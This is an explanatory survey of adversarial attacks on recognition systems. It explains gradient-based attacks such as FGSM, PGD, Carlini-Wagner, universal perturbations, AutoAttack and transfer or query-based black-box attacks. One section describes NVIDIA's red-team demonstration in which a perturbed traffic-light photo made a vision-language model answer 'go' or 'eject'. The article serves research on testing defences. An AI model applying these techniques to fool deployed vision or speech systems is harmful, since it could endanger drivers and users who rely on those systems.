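# Adversarial attacks on image, audio and video recognition systems

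## What adversarial examples are and how attacks are measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a recognition system give a wrong output. The input can be a photograph, a speech recording or a video clip, and people often notice nothing odd about it. The standard example, which *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still uses, is a photograph of a panda. A neural network identifies the animal correctly in the original but misidentifies it in an altered copy that looks the same to the human eye.

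Engineers study adversarial examples because cars read road signs, websites filter sexual images and digital assistants take spoken orders, and somebody may profit from making these systems fail. Other researchers are more interested in how strange the errors are. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) pointed out that an attacker can often reduce a system's accuracy from better than human to no better than random guessing.

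### How a picture or a sound becomes a label

To a computer, a picture is a list of numbers. Each pixel of an ordinary colour image has three values, for red, green and blue, each a whole number from 0 to 255. Software usually divides these values by 255 so that they lie between 0 and 1. CIFAR-10, a collection of pictures in ten classes that researchers often use for these experiments, has images of 32 by 32 pixels, so each image is a list of 3,072 numbers.

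*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes a typical classifier as a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a table of weights, adds a constant to each result and applies a simple non-linear function. The last layer produces one raw score per class. The softmax function then converts these scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, which people read as probabilities. The class with the largest number becomes the label.

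*Audio Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2018) attacks a speech recognition system in which a second of sound is 16,000 samples, each a signed 16-bit number. The system first splits the waveform into 50 frames per second and computes which frequencies each frame contains. For each frame, the network then gives a probability for each letter, the space and a blank. A decoding step merges repeated letters and then drops the blanks, so "a, a, b, blank, blank, b" becomes "abb". In video, one second at 25 frames of 224 by 224 pixels is about 3.8 million numbers, and an attacker with access to the file can change any of them.

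Training a network requires a single number, called the loss, that measures how wrong the network is. For a classifier, this is usually the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct class, which is about 0.1 if that probability is 90% and 4.6 if it is 1%. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is a list of slopes that show how the loss would change if each weight increased slightly. Training uses these slopes to adjust the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and takes the gradient with respect to the input instead. The slope for each value in the picture then shows whether increasing or decreasing that value would make the correct answer less likely. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) noted in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that backpropagation, the ordinary method for computing gradients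 in training, also computes this gradient efficiently.

### The definition, and what a budget of 8/255 allows

Let x be the input, y its correct label and δ the perturbation, the list of changes that the attacker adds to x. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, the paper behind a public leaderboard of defences, count δ as a successful attack when two conditions hold:

- the class with the highest score for x + δ is not y;
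- δ is small enough: ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε.

The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make. Every pixel value in the altered picture must also stay between 0 and 1. The definition assumes that a change this small never alters how a person would label the picture. Carlini and colleagues note that some papers also require the system to have classified the original correctly, while others accept any change of label.

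The double bars stand for a norm, a way of measuring the whole list of changes as one number. Three are common:

- ℓ0 counts how many pixels changed at all, by however much.
- ℓ2 is straight-line length: square every change, add the squares, take the root.
- ℓ∞ is the largest change to any single value.

For CIFAR-10, Croce and colleagues use an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. If a pixel's red value is 120, the attacker may change it to anything from 112 to 128, a shift of up to about 3% of the full scale. The same limit applies to the green and blue values and to every other pixel. A red value of 3 can rise to 11 but can only fall to 0, the minimum. For ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, the budget is 4/255, though smaller changes are sometimes enough. Carlini and Wagner made one well-known ImageNet network misclassify pictures by changing only the lowest-order bit of each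 pixel, a step of 1/255.

The size of an attack budget depends on the norm used to measure it. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, an ℓ∞ distance of 8/255, gives an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74. That is more than three times the ℓ2 budget of 0.5 that Croce and colleagues set for the same images. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, an attacker could change a single value by half its range or every value by a little over 2/255. A model can do well against attacks limited by one norm and badly against attacks limited by the other. Carlini and Wagner concede that none of the three norms perfectly measures what people see as similar, but they rely on earlier work that treats all three as reasonable approximations.

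For audio, the same two researchers measure how loud the perturbation is relative to the original recording by subtracting the recording's peak level in decibels from the perturbation's. At −31 dB, the perturbation's peak amplitude is about 3% of the speech's, which they compare to the difference between the background noise of a quiet room and a person talking.

### What the attacker wants, knows and can touch

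In an untargeted attack, any wrong output counts as a success. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a wrong output t in advance, and the first condition above becomes "the class with the highest score is t". In speech recognition, making a transcriber write "sentense" for "sentence" is technically a successful untargeted attack but has no practical use, so Carlini and Wagner only counted attacks that produced the exact phrase they had chosen. The choice of target also affects the results, and for images they reported separate results for a random wrong class, the easiest one and the hardest one. Older security papers use "targeted" to mean attacks on particular users or samples. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has since published its own taxonomy.

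Attackers differ in how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients directly. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs, or not even those, but can mount a transfer attack by training a surrogate model on similar data, attacking the surrogate, and trying the result on the real target. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, point out that no attacker is completely ignorant of the target. For example, someone attacking an animal classifier knows that it takes pixels as input and was trained on pictures of animals.

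Most tests of defences assume that attackers have the model's weights, though real attackers rarely do. According to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), tests assume white-box access because it permits the strongest attacks and so gives the most accurate measure of a defence. Carlini and colleagues appeal to Kerckhoffs' principle, an old rule of cryptography under which designers should assume that the enemy knows how the system works and keep secret only something easy to replace, such as a key.

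Whether an attacker can edit the input file or only change what a camera or microphone records deserves more attention than it gets. An attacker who edits a file can set each pixel or audio sample exactly. One who puts a sticker on an object has to account for the camera, the angle and the light, and one who plays a sound in a room has to account for the loudspeaker and the microphone. Much research assumes file access without saying so, though Carlini and Wagner stated that they fed their altered recordings directly to the speech system.

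Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, asked instead how far the attacker's input may depart from something innocent. They distinguish five situations:

- The attacker receives an input and may change it only in ways that no person could detect.
- The attacker receives an input and may change it visibly, as long as the content survives.
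- The attacker may submit anything that looks genuine.
- The attacker may submit anything that carries some required content.
- The attacker may submit anything whatever.

Their example of the second situation is a pirate who streams a boxing match past a copyright filter. The viewers want the pirate to succeed and will tolerate a cropped picture or a thick border. A person who fools a face recogniser with a good mask is an example of the third, because the camera never captured the bare face and there is no original image to stay close to. According to *SoK* (2024), a systematisation of work on attackers' knowledge, research began with the first two situations and has only more recently moved on to the third and fourth.

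### Poisoned data and ordinary noise

Unlike the attacks above, which happen after training, poisoning happens before or during it. The attacker tampers with the training data or the model itself, and can plant a backdoor that makes the model classify, for instance, a stop sign with a certain mark on it as a speed-limit sign. Both kinds of attack have success rates, but these aren't comparable according to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, because the success rate of a targeted backdoor and the drop in performance caused by a printed patch measure different risks.

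People also confuse random noise with an attack. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) compared the two on handwritten digits in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, the paper that introduced the term "adversarial example". For one small network, adversarial perturbations with an average size of 0.065 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, caused errors on 100% of the images. Random noise of size 0.3, more than four times as large, caused errors on 4.3%. Even when they added so much noise that people could hardly read the digits, the classifier got 51% of them right.

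Goodfellow and colleagues explain that random changes to some pixels raise a score while changes to others lower it, so on average the effects cancel. An attacker chooses the sign of each change so that it does harm, and thousands of tiny effects add up.

A system can pass extensive random testing and still be easy to attack, because an attacker searches for the rare inputs that make it fail. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A tester who runs a million trials has less than a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure.

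### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Suppose a tester has 1,000 pictures and the model labels 920 of them correctly, which is a clean accuracy of 92%. The tester then attacks every picture within a stated budget, and a picture counts as correct only if the model labels it correctly under every attack. If 660 pictures meet this standard, the model's robust accuracy is 66%.

That 66% is an upper bound. Finding the exact figure would require trying every allowed change, and with 17 settings for each of 3,072 values, the number of candidate images has about 3,780 digits. A shortcut is unlikely, since Croce and colleagues cite proofs that the exact calculation is NP-hard (no known method stays feasible as the problem grows) even for single-layer networks. Testers therefore use the best attacks they have, and a better attack can later lower the score but never raise it. Certified robustness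 requires a proof that no change within the budget alters the output for a given picture. Counting the pictures with such a proof gives a lower bound, which is often very pessimistic.

A weak attack therefore makes a defence look stronger than it is. Some defences cause this problem through gradient masking, in which they flatten or scramble the gradients so that attacks that follow gradients fail to find adversarial examples that still exist. Testers can address this with an adaptive attack, which they design with knowledge of the particular defence. Carlini and colleagues consider an evaluation without one fundamentally flawed.

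Robust accuracy at a single budget is also an incomplete measure. Biggio and Roli recommend plotting accuracy against a growing budget, because the model that does better on clean pictures may collapse sooner. RobustBench remains the most widely used benchmark, according to *VanillaBench* (2026), but it lists no ordinary models for comparison, so it doesn't show how much accuracy on unaltered pictures a defence sacrifices. Robust models are still substantially less accurate on these pictures than ordinary ones.

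### Where the small-change rule came from

Adversarial attacks were first used against spam filters. Biggio and Roli date the research to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that changing a few words could get a message past a simple filter. Spammers could misspell words that counted against the message and add words that counted in its favour. By 2006 and 2007 they were putting their text inside images and covering it with random patterns so that software could not read it.

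In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first published in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues used gradients to fool the more complicated, non-linear classifiers that many researchers had hoped would resist attacks better. They altered a handwritten 3 until a classifier read it as a 7. They also attacked detectors of malicious PDF files, where the attacker could only add items. Five to ten additions got nearly every malicious file past a linear detector, and a surrogate model trained on just 100 files worked almost as well as full knowledge of the target. The neural networks in this test seemed much harder to fool at first because their scores were nearly flat across large regions, so the gradient gave no direction, an effect later called gradient masking. Once the team also pulled each file towards known harmless ones, the attacks fooled the neural networks too.

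Szegedy and colleagues made the same discovery later in 2013 while studying what networks had learned, rather than security. They searched for the smallest change to an image, measured by ℓ2 length, that would change the network's label for it. The changes they found were almost invisible, but they made a leading image network classify a series of unrelated photographs as ostriches.

The habit of measuring attacks by tiny changes comes from this second paper, where it made sense as a test of stability, but it is an odd rule for security. Biggio and Roli say the main misconception about attacks on trained models is that adversarial examples should be minimally altered, since a real attacker would use all the freedom available and aim for a confident error. Gilmer and colleagues went further and called most defence papers toy games unrelated to any specific security concern. Carlini and colleagues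 grant that small-norm limits match real threats poorly, but reply that a model which fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against an attacker with more freedom. That reply is convincing for attackers who can edit the file, but much weaker for those who must go through a camera or a microphone. They have more freedom in some respects and far less in others, and a change of 8/255 may be lost when a camera captures the image.

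The evidence on these attacks accordingly comes in several kinds, which support different claims:

- Laboratory experiments on files show that a perturbation exists within a stated budget, and cannot show that anyone could deliver it in the field.
- Tests on closed commercial systems prove that an attack works without inside knowledge, though only on the version that was running that day.
- Physical trials show that an attack survives printing, distance and light, usually for a handful of objects in a handful of places.
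- With a defence benchmark, readers can compare models under the same attacks, but the scores are upper bounds and do not carry over to other budgets.
- Proofs rule out every attack within the budget, including those nobody has invented yet, and leave everything outside it open.
- Field records, such as incident reports and surveys of practitioners, show what attackers have actually done, minus whatever nobody noticed or reported.
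- Official programmes reveal what governments consider worth testing and regulating, which is no proof that the threat is large or that a defence works.

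## Attacks on image classifiers with full access to the model

The main white-box attacks use the gradient of the loss with respect to the input image. Most of them limit the size of the perturbation and try to maximize the loss within that limit, while the Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification.

### Why tiny changes add up

The effect is easiest to see in a linear classifier, which multiplies each value of the picture by a weight and adds up the products. Suppose a positive total means "gibbon" and a negative total means "panda". A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose also that the weights, some positive and some negative, have a mean absolute size of 0.01. The attacker moves every value by 1/255, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. Each move raises the total, and together they raise it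 by

150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9.

If the picture starts with a score of −2.9, or a 5% probability of "gibbon", it ends with a score of about 3, or a 95% probability. No pixel value changes by more than one brightness level out of 256.

If the attacker picks the signs at random instead, most of the changes to the score cancel out. With weights of roughly equal size, the score typically moves by √150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 0.015, and the probability of "gibbon" stays at 5%. Both perturbations have the same ℓ∞ size, but the chosen signs have 388 times the effect. Their effect grows with the number of values in the picture, while that of random signs grows only with its square root. On a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 values, chosen signs would move the score by only 0.12 with the same step and weights of the same size.

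Goodfellow and colleagues showed that, in general, the score grows by εmn, where m is the mean absolute weight and n is the number of values. They added that an ordinary image file does not record differences below 1/255, so a sensible classifier should ignore changes that small.

Goodfellow and colleagues supposed that real networks, though not linear, come close enough because engineers build them from nearly linear parts to make them easier to train. The evidence is mixed. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the path from a picture to its adversarial example crosses many separate linear pieces, which contradicts the assumption of one linear region around each picture. But Carlini and Wagner had earlier found that the target class's raw score rises almost in a straight line along this path, with a correlation above 0.9.

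### One step: the fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues turned the linear argument into an attack, the fast gradient sign method:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

Here L is the loss for the correct label y, and ∇ₓL is the list of slopes, one per value of the picture. The attacker runs the network once forwards to get the loss and once backwards to get the slopes, keeps only their signs, and moves every value by the full ε. The size of each slope doesn't matter, because an ℓ∞ budget allows every value to move equally far, and even a shallow slope is worth using. For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the chosen wrong label t and moves every value the other way, which makes t more likely.

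In the original 2014 results on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, attacks with a budget of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 gave a simple linear classifier an error rate of 99.9%. A neural network got 89.4% of the attacked digits wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%. People can still read the digits easily at that budget because the originals are almost pure black and white. On CIFAR-10, a network misclassified 87.15% of the attacked pictures at a budget of 0.1, which is not comparable with today's 8/255 because the pixel values were rescaled first.

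A single-step attack is much weaker when the attacker wants a particular wrong answer. Carlini and Wagner tested this in 2016 on Inception v3, an ImageNet network, allowing any ε. The attack reached a randomly chosen target class for 2% of the pictures and the least likely class for none. A version that took many small steps reached the random target for 99% and the least likely class for 98%. The single step relies on slopes calculated at the original picture, which no longer apply after a large step.

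### Many steps: projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, recomputes the slopes after every small step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test. One step is

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y))),

where α is the step size and Π is the projection, which returns any picture that has left the budget to the nearest allowed one. Under an ℓ∞ budget, projection just means clipping. A value that has moved more than ε from its original goes back to the limit, and a value below 0 or above 1 goes back to 0 or 1. Under an ℓ2 budget, the attacker shrinks the whole perturbation until its length is ε.

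Take again a red value of 120, which may end anywhere from 112 to 128 when ε = 8/255, and a step size of 2/255. Mądry and colleagues start from a random point inside the budget, say 125. With invented slopes, seven steps could go like this:

| Step | Sign of the slope | After the step | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | 127 | 127 |
| 2 | + | 129 | 128 |
| 3 | + | 130 | 128 |
| 4 | − | 126 | 126 |
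| 5 | − | 124 | 124 |
| 6 | + | 126 | 126 |
| 7 | + | 128 | 128 |

The sign can flip, as at step 4, because the slope for one value depends on all the others, which have changed by then. The fast gradient sign method would have set this value to 128 or 112 in its only step.

The extra steps matter most against networks that resist attack. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on attacked pictures, and it labelled 87.3% of unaltered pictures correctly. At a budget of 8/255, its accuracy was 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Testing with only the one-step attack would have overstated its robustness by more than ten percentage points.

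Mądry and colleagues also tested whether PGD misses points with much higher loss. For five pictures from each of two datasets, they restarted it from 100,000 random points and compared the final losses. The end points lay far apart, but their losses were nearly the same, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find much higher losses, though they granted that isolated points with such losses might exist. A high loss, however, turned out to be an imperfect guide to whether an attack succeeds.

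### The smallest change that succeeds

Carlini and Wagner asked how small a perturbation can be and still make the network answer t. "The network answers t" is a yes-or-no condition, which gives an optimiser no slope to follow. They replaced it with a penalty that falls gradually as t gains on the other classes:

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ), where

f(x′) = max( largest Z(x′)ᵢ with i ≠ t, minus Z(x′)ₜ ; −κ ).

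Z(x′)ᵢ is the network's raw score for class i, before softmax. If "panda" has a score of 9 and the target "gibbon" has 4, f is 5. f reaches 0 when the two scores are equal. With κ = 0, the penalty stops falling there, and the optimiser can then only shrink δ. An attacker who wants a high-confidence error sets κ higher, such as to 5, so that the penalty keeps falling until "gibbon" leads by 5.

Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. Carlini and Wagner ensure this without clipping by writing the attacked picture as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and optimising w. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, any w gives a valid picture.

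The constant c sets how heavily the attack penalises failure to fool the classifier, relative to the size of the change. On MNIST the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, because leaving the picture unchanged gave a lower total penalty. With c above 1 it always succeeded, but made larger changes than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore search for the smallest c that works. When they compared possible penalty functions, they tried 20 values of c per picture and ran 10,000 optimisation steps for each, whereas the fast gradient sign method takes a single step. Even so, each of their attacks took at most a few minutes per picture.

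With a random target class on MNIST, attacks needed perturbations about a quarter larger when the penalty was the ordinary training loss instead of the difference in raw scores. Softmax causes this by pushing a confident network's scores towards 0 and 1, which leaves almost no gradient near the original image. A value of c large enough for the attack to make progress there is far too large once the gradient recovers.

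Carlini and Wagner made classifiers give the wrong label they had chosen for 100% of the pictures they used from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, even when that label was the hardest to reach. For a randomly chosen label on ImageNet, the changes had an average ℓ2 length of 0.96. Spread evenly over a picture's 268,203 values, a change of that length would alter each value by less than half a brightness level. Rounding to whole levels can undo changes this small, which most earlier work had ignored. Carlini and Wagner counted an attack as successful only if it still worked after rounding, and when rounding weakened an attack, they could repair it by adjusting pixels one at a time.

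Carlini and Wagner built the attack to test defensive distillation, a defence that trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first. Its inventors had reported that it cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner found that distillation made the raw scores about 80 times larger, so the probabilities rounded to exactly 1 and 0 and the gradients to zero. An attack on the raw scores avoids this effect, called gradient masking, and theirs succeeded against distilled networks 100% of the time.

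### One perturbation for many pictures

The attacks so far compute a new perturbation for every picture. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single δ that changes the label of most pictures it is added to. Their procedure builds it up gradually:

1. Start with δ = 0 and a set of sample pictures.
2. Add δ to the next picture. If the label changes, go on to another picture.
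3. If the label stays the same, compute the smallest extra change that would push this picture over the boundary into another class, and add it to δ.
4. Project δ back into the budget.
5. Pass through the set again until δ changes the labels of the desired share of pictures.

Moosavi-Dezfooli et al. (2017) built each perturbation from 10,000 ImageNet pictures and tested it on 50,000 others. With an ℓ∞ budget of 10/255, a single perturbation changed the predicted labels of 77.8% to 93.7% of the test pictures, depending on which of six networks they attacked. A perturbation built from only 500 pictures, fewer than one per class, still changed more than 30% of the labels on one network.

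These rates need careful interpretation because the budget was two and a half times the 4/255 now common for ImageNet, and the researchers counted every change of label, even on pictures the network had already misclassified. The networks also had no defence. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained the most vulnerable one further on pictures with universal perturbations and then computed a new perturbation against it, the rate fell from 93.7% but remained high at 76.2%.

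The network assigned most of the perturbed pictures to a few classes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggested that these classes take up large regions of the space of possible pictures, so moving a picture in a fixed direction tends to put it in one of them. This is useful to an attacker because most of the computation happens beforehand. Once the perturbation exists, using it takes one addition per picture and no access to the network.

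### AutoAttack and the problem of weak tests

By 2020 most researchers who proposed a defence tested it with PGD, each with their own step size, number of steps and loss. A poor choice made the defence look good. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, wanted a test with nothing left to tune. AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts a picture as broken if any of them succeeds:

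- Auto-PGD with the ordinary training loss. It begins with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at fixed points, which for a run of 100 steps come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70 and so on. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or the best result has stalled, it halves the step size and resumes from the best picture so far.
- Auto-PGD with a loss built from differences between raw scores. It aims in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
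- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that crosses into another class, again with nine targets.
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients at all. It makes random changes, looks at the scores and keeps what helps, for up to 5,000 queries.

The new loss in the second attack addresses the weakness that Carlini and Wagner had exposed. In its untargeted form it is

DLR = −(correct score − highest wrong score) / (highest score − third-highest score).

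Suppose a network gives three classes the scores 10, 7 and 4, and the first class is correct. The DLR loss is −3/6, or −0.5, and softmax gives the correct class a probability of 95%. Multiplying all the scores by 100 changes neither the network's label for any picture nor the DLR loss. But the probability now rounds to exactly 1, so the training loss has a gradient of zero and ordinary PGD cannot use it to choose how to change the picture. Carlini and Wagner's raw-score difference still has a nonzero gradient but grows a hundredfold, and Croce and Hein wanted a loss that such rescaling would not affect.

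They found this problem in a CIFAR-10 defence. Its accuracy was 81.3% on unaltered pictures and 79.7% under Auto-PGD with the training loss, but fell to 40.2% under the full AutoAttack.

No single attack was reliable. The table gives Croce and Hein's results for the CIFAR-10 network by Mądry and colleagues and for three 2020 defences by Pang and colleagues, Chan and colleagues, and Xiao and colleagues. Each figure is the percentage of images still classified correctly at a budget of about 8/255.

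| Network | No attack | Auto-PGD, training loss | Auto-PGD, score differences | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.1 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 |
| Pang and colleagues | 93.5 | 89.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 0.0 |
| Chan and colleagues | 93.8 | 2.1 | 0.5 | 58.1 | 71.4 | 0.3 |
| Xiao and colleagues | 79.3 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 |

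The first attack alone would have made the second network look almost invulnerable. On the fourth network, FAB failed on every picture and the attack without gradients did best, which is a strong sign of gradient masking. The combined figure for that network is lower than the figure for any single attack because different attacks succeed on different pictures.

Croce and Hein tested 49 deterministic networks. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for 48 of them, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and more than 30 in eight. For the remaining network, it came within 0.03 points of an attack that had used 180 restarts. A version of AutoAttack that averages the gradient over 20 runs of the network also gave lower figures for all nine randomised models in the study.

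Mądry and colleagues' conjecture holds reasonably well for their own network, whose reported robust accuracy of 47.0% fell only to 44.0% under AutoAttack. It does not help someone testing an unfamiliar defence, because PGD may fail there for reasons unrelated to robustness. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test and do not claim that it is the strongest possible attack.

### What a newer attack adds

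Researchers still find gaps in the standard methods. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SDM*, a preprint from May 2026, point to a simple flaw in any attack that only raises the training loss. They give two altered versions of the same picture:

- In one, the correct class has a probability of 30.25% and the strongest wrong class 20.24%. The loss is 1.196, and the attack has failed.
- In the other, the correct class has 34.74% and a wrong class 57.45%. The loss is only 1.057, and the attack has succeeded.

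The training loss depends only on the correct class's probability, so PGD can spread the lost probability over many wrong classes without making any of them more probable than the correct one. On one defended CIFAR-10 network, Liu and colleagues found 190 images on which PGD failed but an attack using the Carlini-Wagner loss succeeded.

Sequential Difference Maximization first lowers the probability of the correct class. It then raises the probability of the leading wrong class by lowering those of competing classes, starting with the second-ranked class, then the third, and so on. The attack failed on 20 of the 190 images on which PGD had failed.

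The new attack is modestly stronger than earlier ones. Averaged over four defences of one CIFAR-10 network, at a budget of 8/255, it succeeded on 54.3% of pictures, compared with 49.3% for PGD and 50.1% for Auto-PGD. But an attack using the Carlini-Wagner loss, from 2016, reached 52.5% at the same budget, so that older loss already gives more than half of the improvement over PGD. In Liu and colleagues' own CIFAR-10 results, Auto-PGD is slightly ahead at ℓ∞ budgets of 16/255 and above, although they write that their attack is best at every budget they tried.

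The evidence that the new attack is faster is stronger. Each step takes about the same amount of computation in all these attacks, and the new one did best at every total from 10 to 1,000 steps, whereas Auto-PGD levelled off only after about 500. This matters to people who test many models with limited computing resources. Liu and colleagues report that the new attack is about as strong as the full AutoAttack, and that combining the two gives better results. The method has more settings than PGD, and they chose the values by trial and error, so a tester with a new kind of network may have to tune them again, which AutoAttack was meant to make unnecessary.

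### A vision-language model at a red light

The same procedure works on models that answer questions about pictures. The chip company NVIDIA demonstrated this in *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models*, a post dated January 28, 2026 on its *AI Red Team* page. It attacked PaliGemma 2, an openly available vision-language model, which takes a picture and a text and replies in text. The version tested accepts pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 values, as in the linear example. NVIDIA gave it a photograph of a red traffic light and the question "should I stop or go?", and it answered "stop".

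A language model produces its answer in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score. If it always picks the highest score, it works like a classifier with one class per token. NVIDIA used the loss

−(score of "go" − score of "stop")

and ran PGD on the picture to lower it, leaving the question alone. This is the same kind of raw-score difference that Carlini and Wagner used, here between two chosen words. After four steps "stop" still led by 13.1 to 11.8. After eight, "go" led by 13.3 to 9.1, and after twenty by 13.7 to 5.6. Most of the movement came from "stop", which lost 7.6 points between the fourth step and the twentieth while "go" gained 1.9. The final gap makes "go" more than 3,000 times as probable as "stop".

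An ordinary traffic-light classifier can only output labels its designers listed, even when it is wrong. PaliGemma 2, however, output "eject" when NVIDIA optimised the attack for that word. A program that acts on the model's output may have no rule for such a word, so NVIDIA recommends checking outputs as well as inputs.

The example used one photograph and one question, and NVIDIA doesn't give the perturbation budget or step size, so it provides little evidence of how robust the model is compared with others. It does show that twenty steps of a well-known method can make a model of this newer type fail as image classifiers did in 2014.

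Whether anyone could do this to a working product depends on the attacker's access. Carlini and Wagner called full access a realistic assumption, because an attacker without it can develop the attack on a surrogate model and transfer it to the target. Anyone can download PaliGemma 2's weights, so a company that used the model unchanged would give attackers white-box access without the need for a surrogate. But NVIDIA's attacker also knew the exact question put to the model and could set every pixel it received. NVIDIA notes that real attackers rarely control a whole image. When NVIDIA confined the change to an adversarial patch, the result depended on pixel-perfect placement, and NVIDIA judged the patch unlikely to work as a physical sticker.

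## Attacks on image systems whose internals are hidden

Most commercial image services keep their models' weights secret, but an attacker can still mount a transfer attack from a surrogate model. If the service returns probabilities, the attacker can estimate the gradient from them, or make random changes to the image and keep the ones that help. An attack is still possible if the service returns only a label, but the attacker learns less from each query.

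### Transfer from a surrogate model

In a transfer attack, the attacker finishes altering the picture before sending anything to the target model. According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), anywhere from a few percent to almost 100% of the adversarial examples that fool one model can also fool another, depending on the two models and the data.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, tested how well attacks transfer between five ImageNet networks: VGG-16, GoogLeNet and three versions of ResNet. They took 100 photographs that all five labelled correctly, attacked each network in turn and tested the altered pictures on the other four. Untargeted attacks transferred well, with the second network labelling only 5% to 39% of the pictures correctly, depending on the pair. Targeted attacks produced the chosen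 label every time on the network they were computed on, but at most 4% of the time on any other.

Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of different networks on ImageNet were almost at right angles. This counts against Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation that transfer occurs because perturbations line up with the models' weights, which should make the gradients point in similar directions. The networks' class boundaries, however, were in similar positions. Liu and colleagues moved a photograph of an anemone fish along VGG-16's gradient and along a random direction, and recorded each network's label at every point. The region with the correct label was small and had much the same outline in all five networks, so a large enough step in a direction that fools one network leaves the correct region in the others too.

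Farther from the original, the networks disagreed about the label. No network assigned more than 21 of the 1,000 possible labels within the plane. This helps explain why targeted transfer is harder. An untargeted attack only has to leave a region that the networks share, but a targeted attack has to reach the region for a particular label, which the second network may place elsewhere. These plots come from a single photograph, so they illustrate the explanation more than they prove it.

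An attacker can improve the odds by attacking several surrogates at once. For a target label t and k surrogates, Liu and colleagues minimise

−log( α₁p₁ + α₂p₂ + … + αₖpₖ ) + λ · d(x, x + δ),

where pᵢ is the probability that surrogate i gives to t for the altered picture, the weights αᵢ add up to 1, and d measures the size of the change. Suppose three of four equally weighted surrogates give the target label a probability of 90% and the fourth gives it 0%. The first term is then 0.39. It falls to 0.11 if the fourth surrogate also reaches 90%, so the attack gains by fooling the last one as well.

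The researchers computed attacks on four networks and tested them on the fifth. In the targeted attacks, the fifth network gave the chosen label for 11% of the pictures when it was GoogLeNet and for 46% when it was ResNet-50. In the untargeted attacks, the fifth network labelled at most 6% of the pictures correctly. But the perturbations were large, because the researchers set λ to zero, which removed the penalty on size. The targeted pictures differed from the originals by a root mean square of about 31 brightness levels out of 255, whereas a budget of 16/255 limits the change in any value to 16.

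Varying the input serves a similar purpose. At each step the attacker randomly crops, resizes or recolours the picture before computing the gradient. The attack then has to find a perturbation that still works after small changes to the picture, rather than one that works only when every pixel lines up exactly with one surrogate's input.

### Estimating the gradient from probabilities

When a service returns probabilities, the attacker can compute a loss L from them and measure its slope directly. The attacker raises one colour value of one pixel by a small amount h, lowers it by h, and divides the difference between the two losses by 2h. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 such values, so a single gradient takes 301,056 queries. Twenty steps of PGD would take about six million.

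It is much cheaper to change all the values at once with random patterns:

g ≈ (1 / 2nσ) · Σᵢ [ L(x + σuᵢ) − L(x − σuᵢ) ] · uᵢ.

Each uᵢ is a pattern of random noise over the whole picture, σ is a small number that scales it, and n is the number of patterns. Suppose adding one pattern lowers the probability of "panda" from 90.0% to 89.8% and subtracting it raises the probability to 90.2%. Adding the pattern makes recognition worse, so it gets a positive weight in the sum. A pattern that makes no difference gets a weight of zero. If σ is small, the average over many patterns approaches the true gradient.

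With 50 patterns, or 100 queries, the estimate is very rough. For a picture of this size, it typically points about 89 degrees away from the true gradient. That is still about seven times better aligned than a random direction, and the attacker can take many such steps. The method fails if the returned probabilities don't change, for example because the service rounds them.

### Random search with squares

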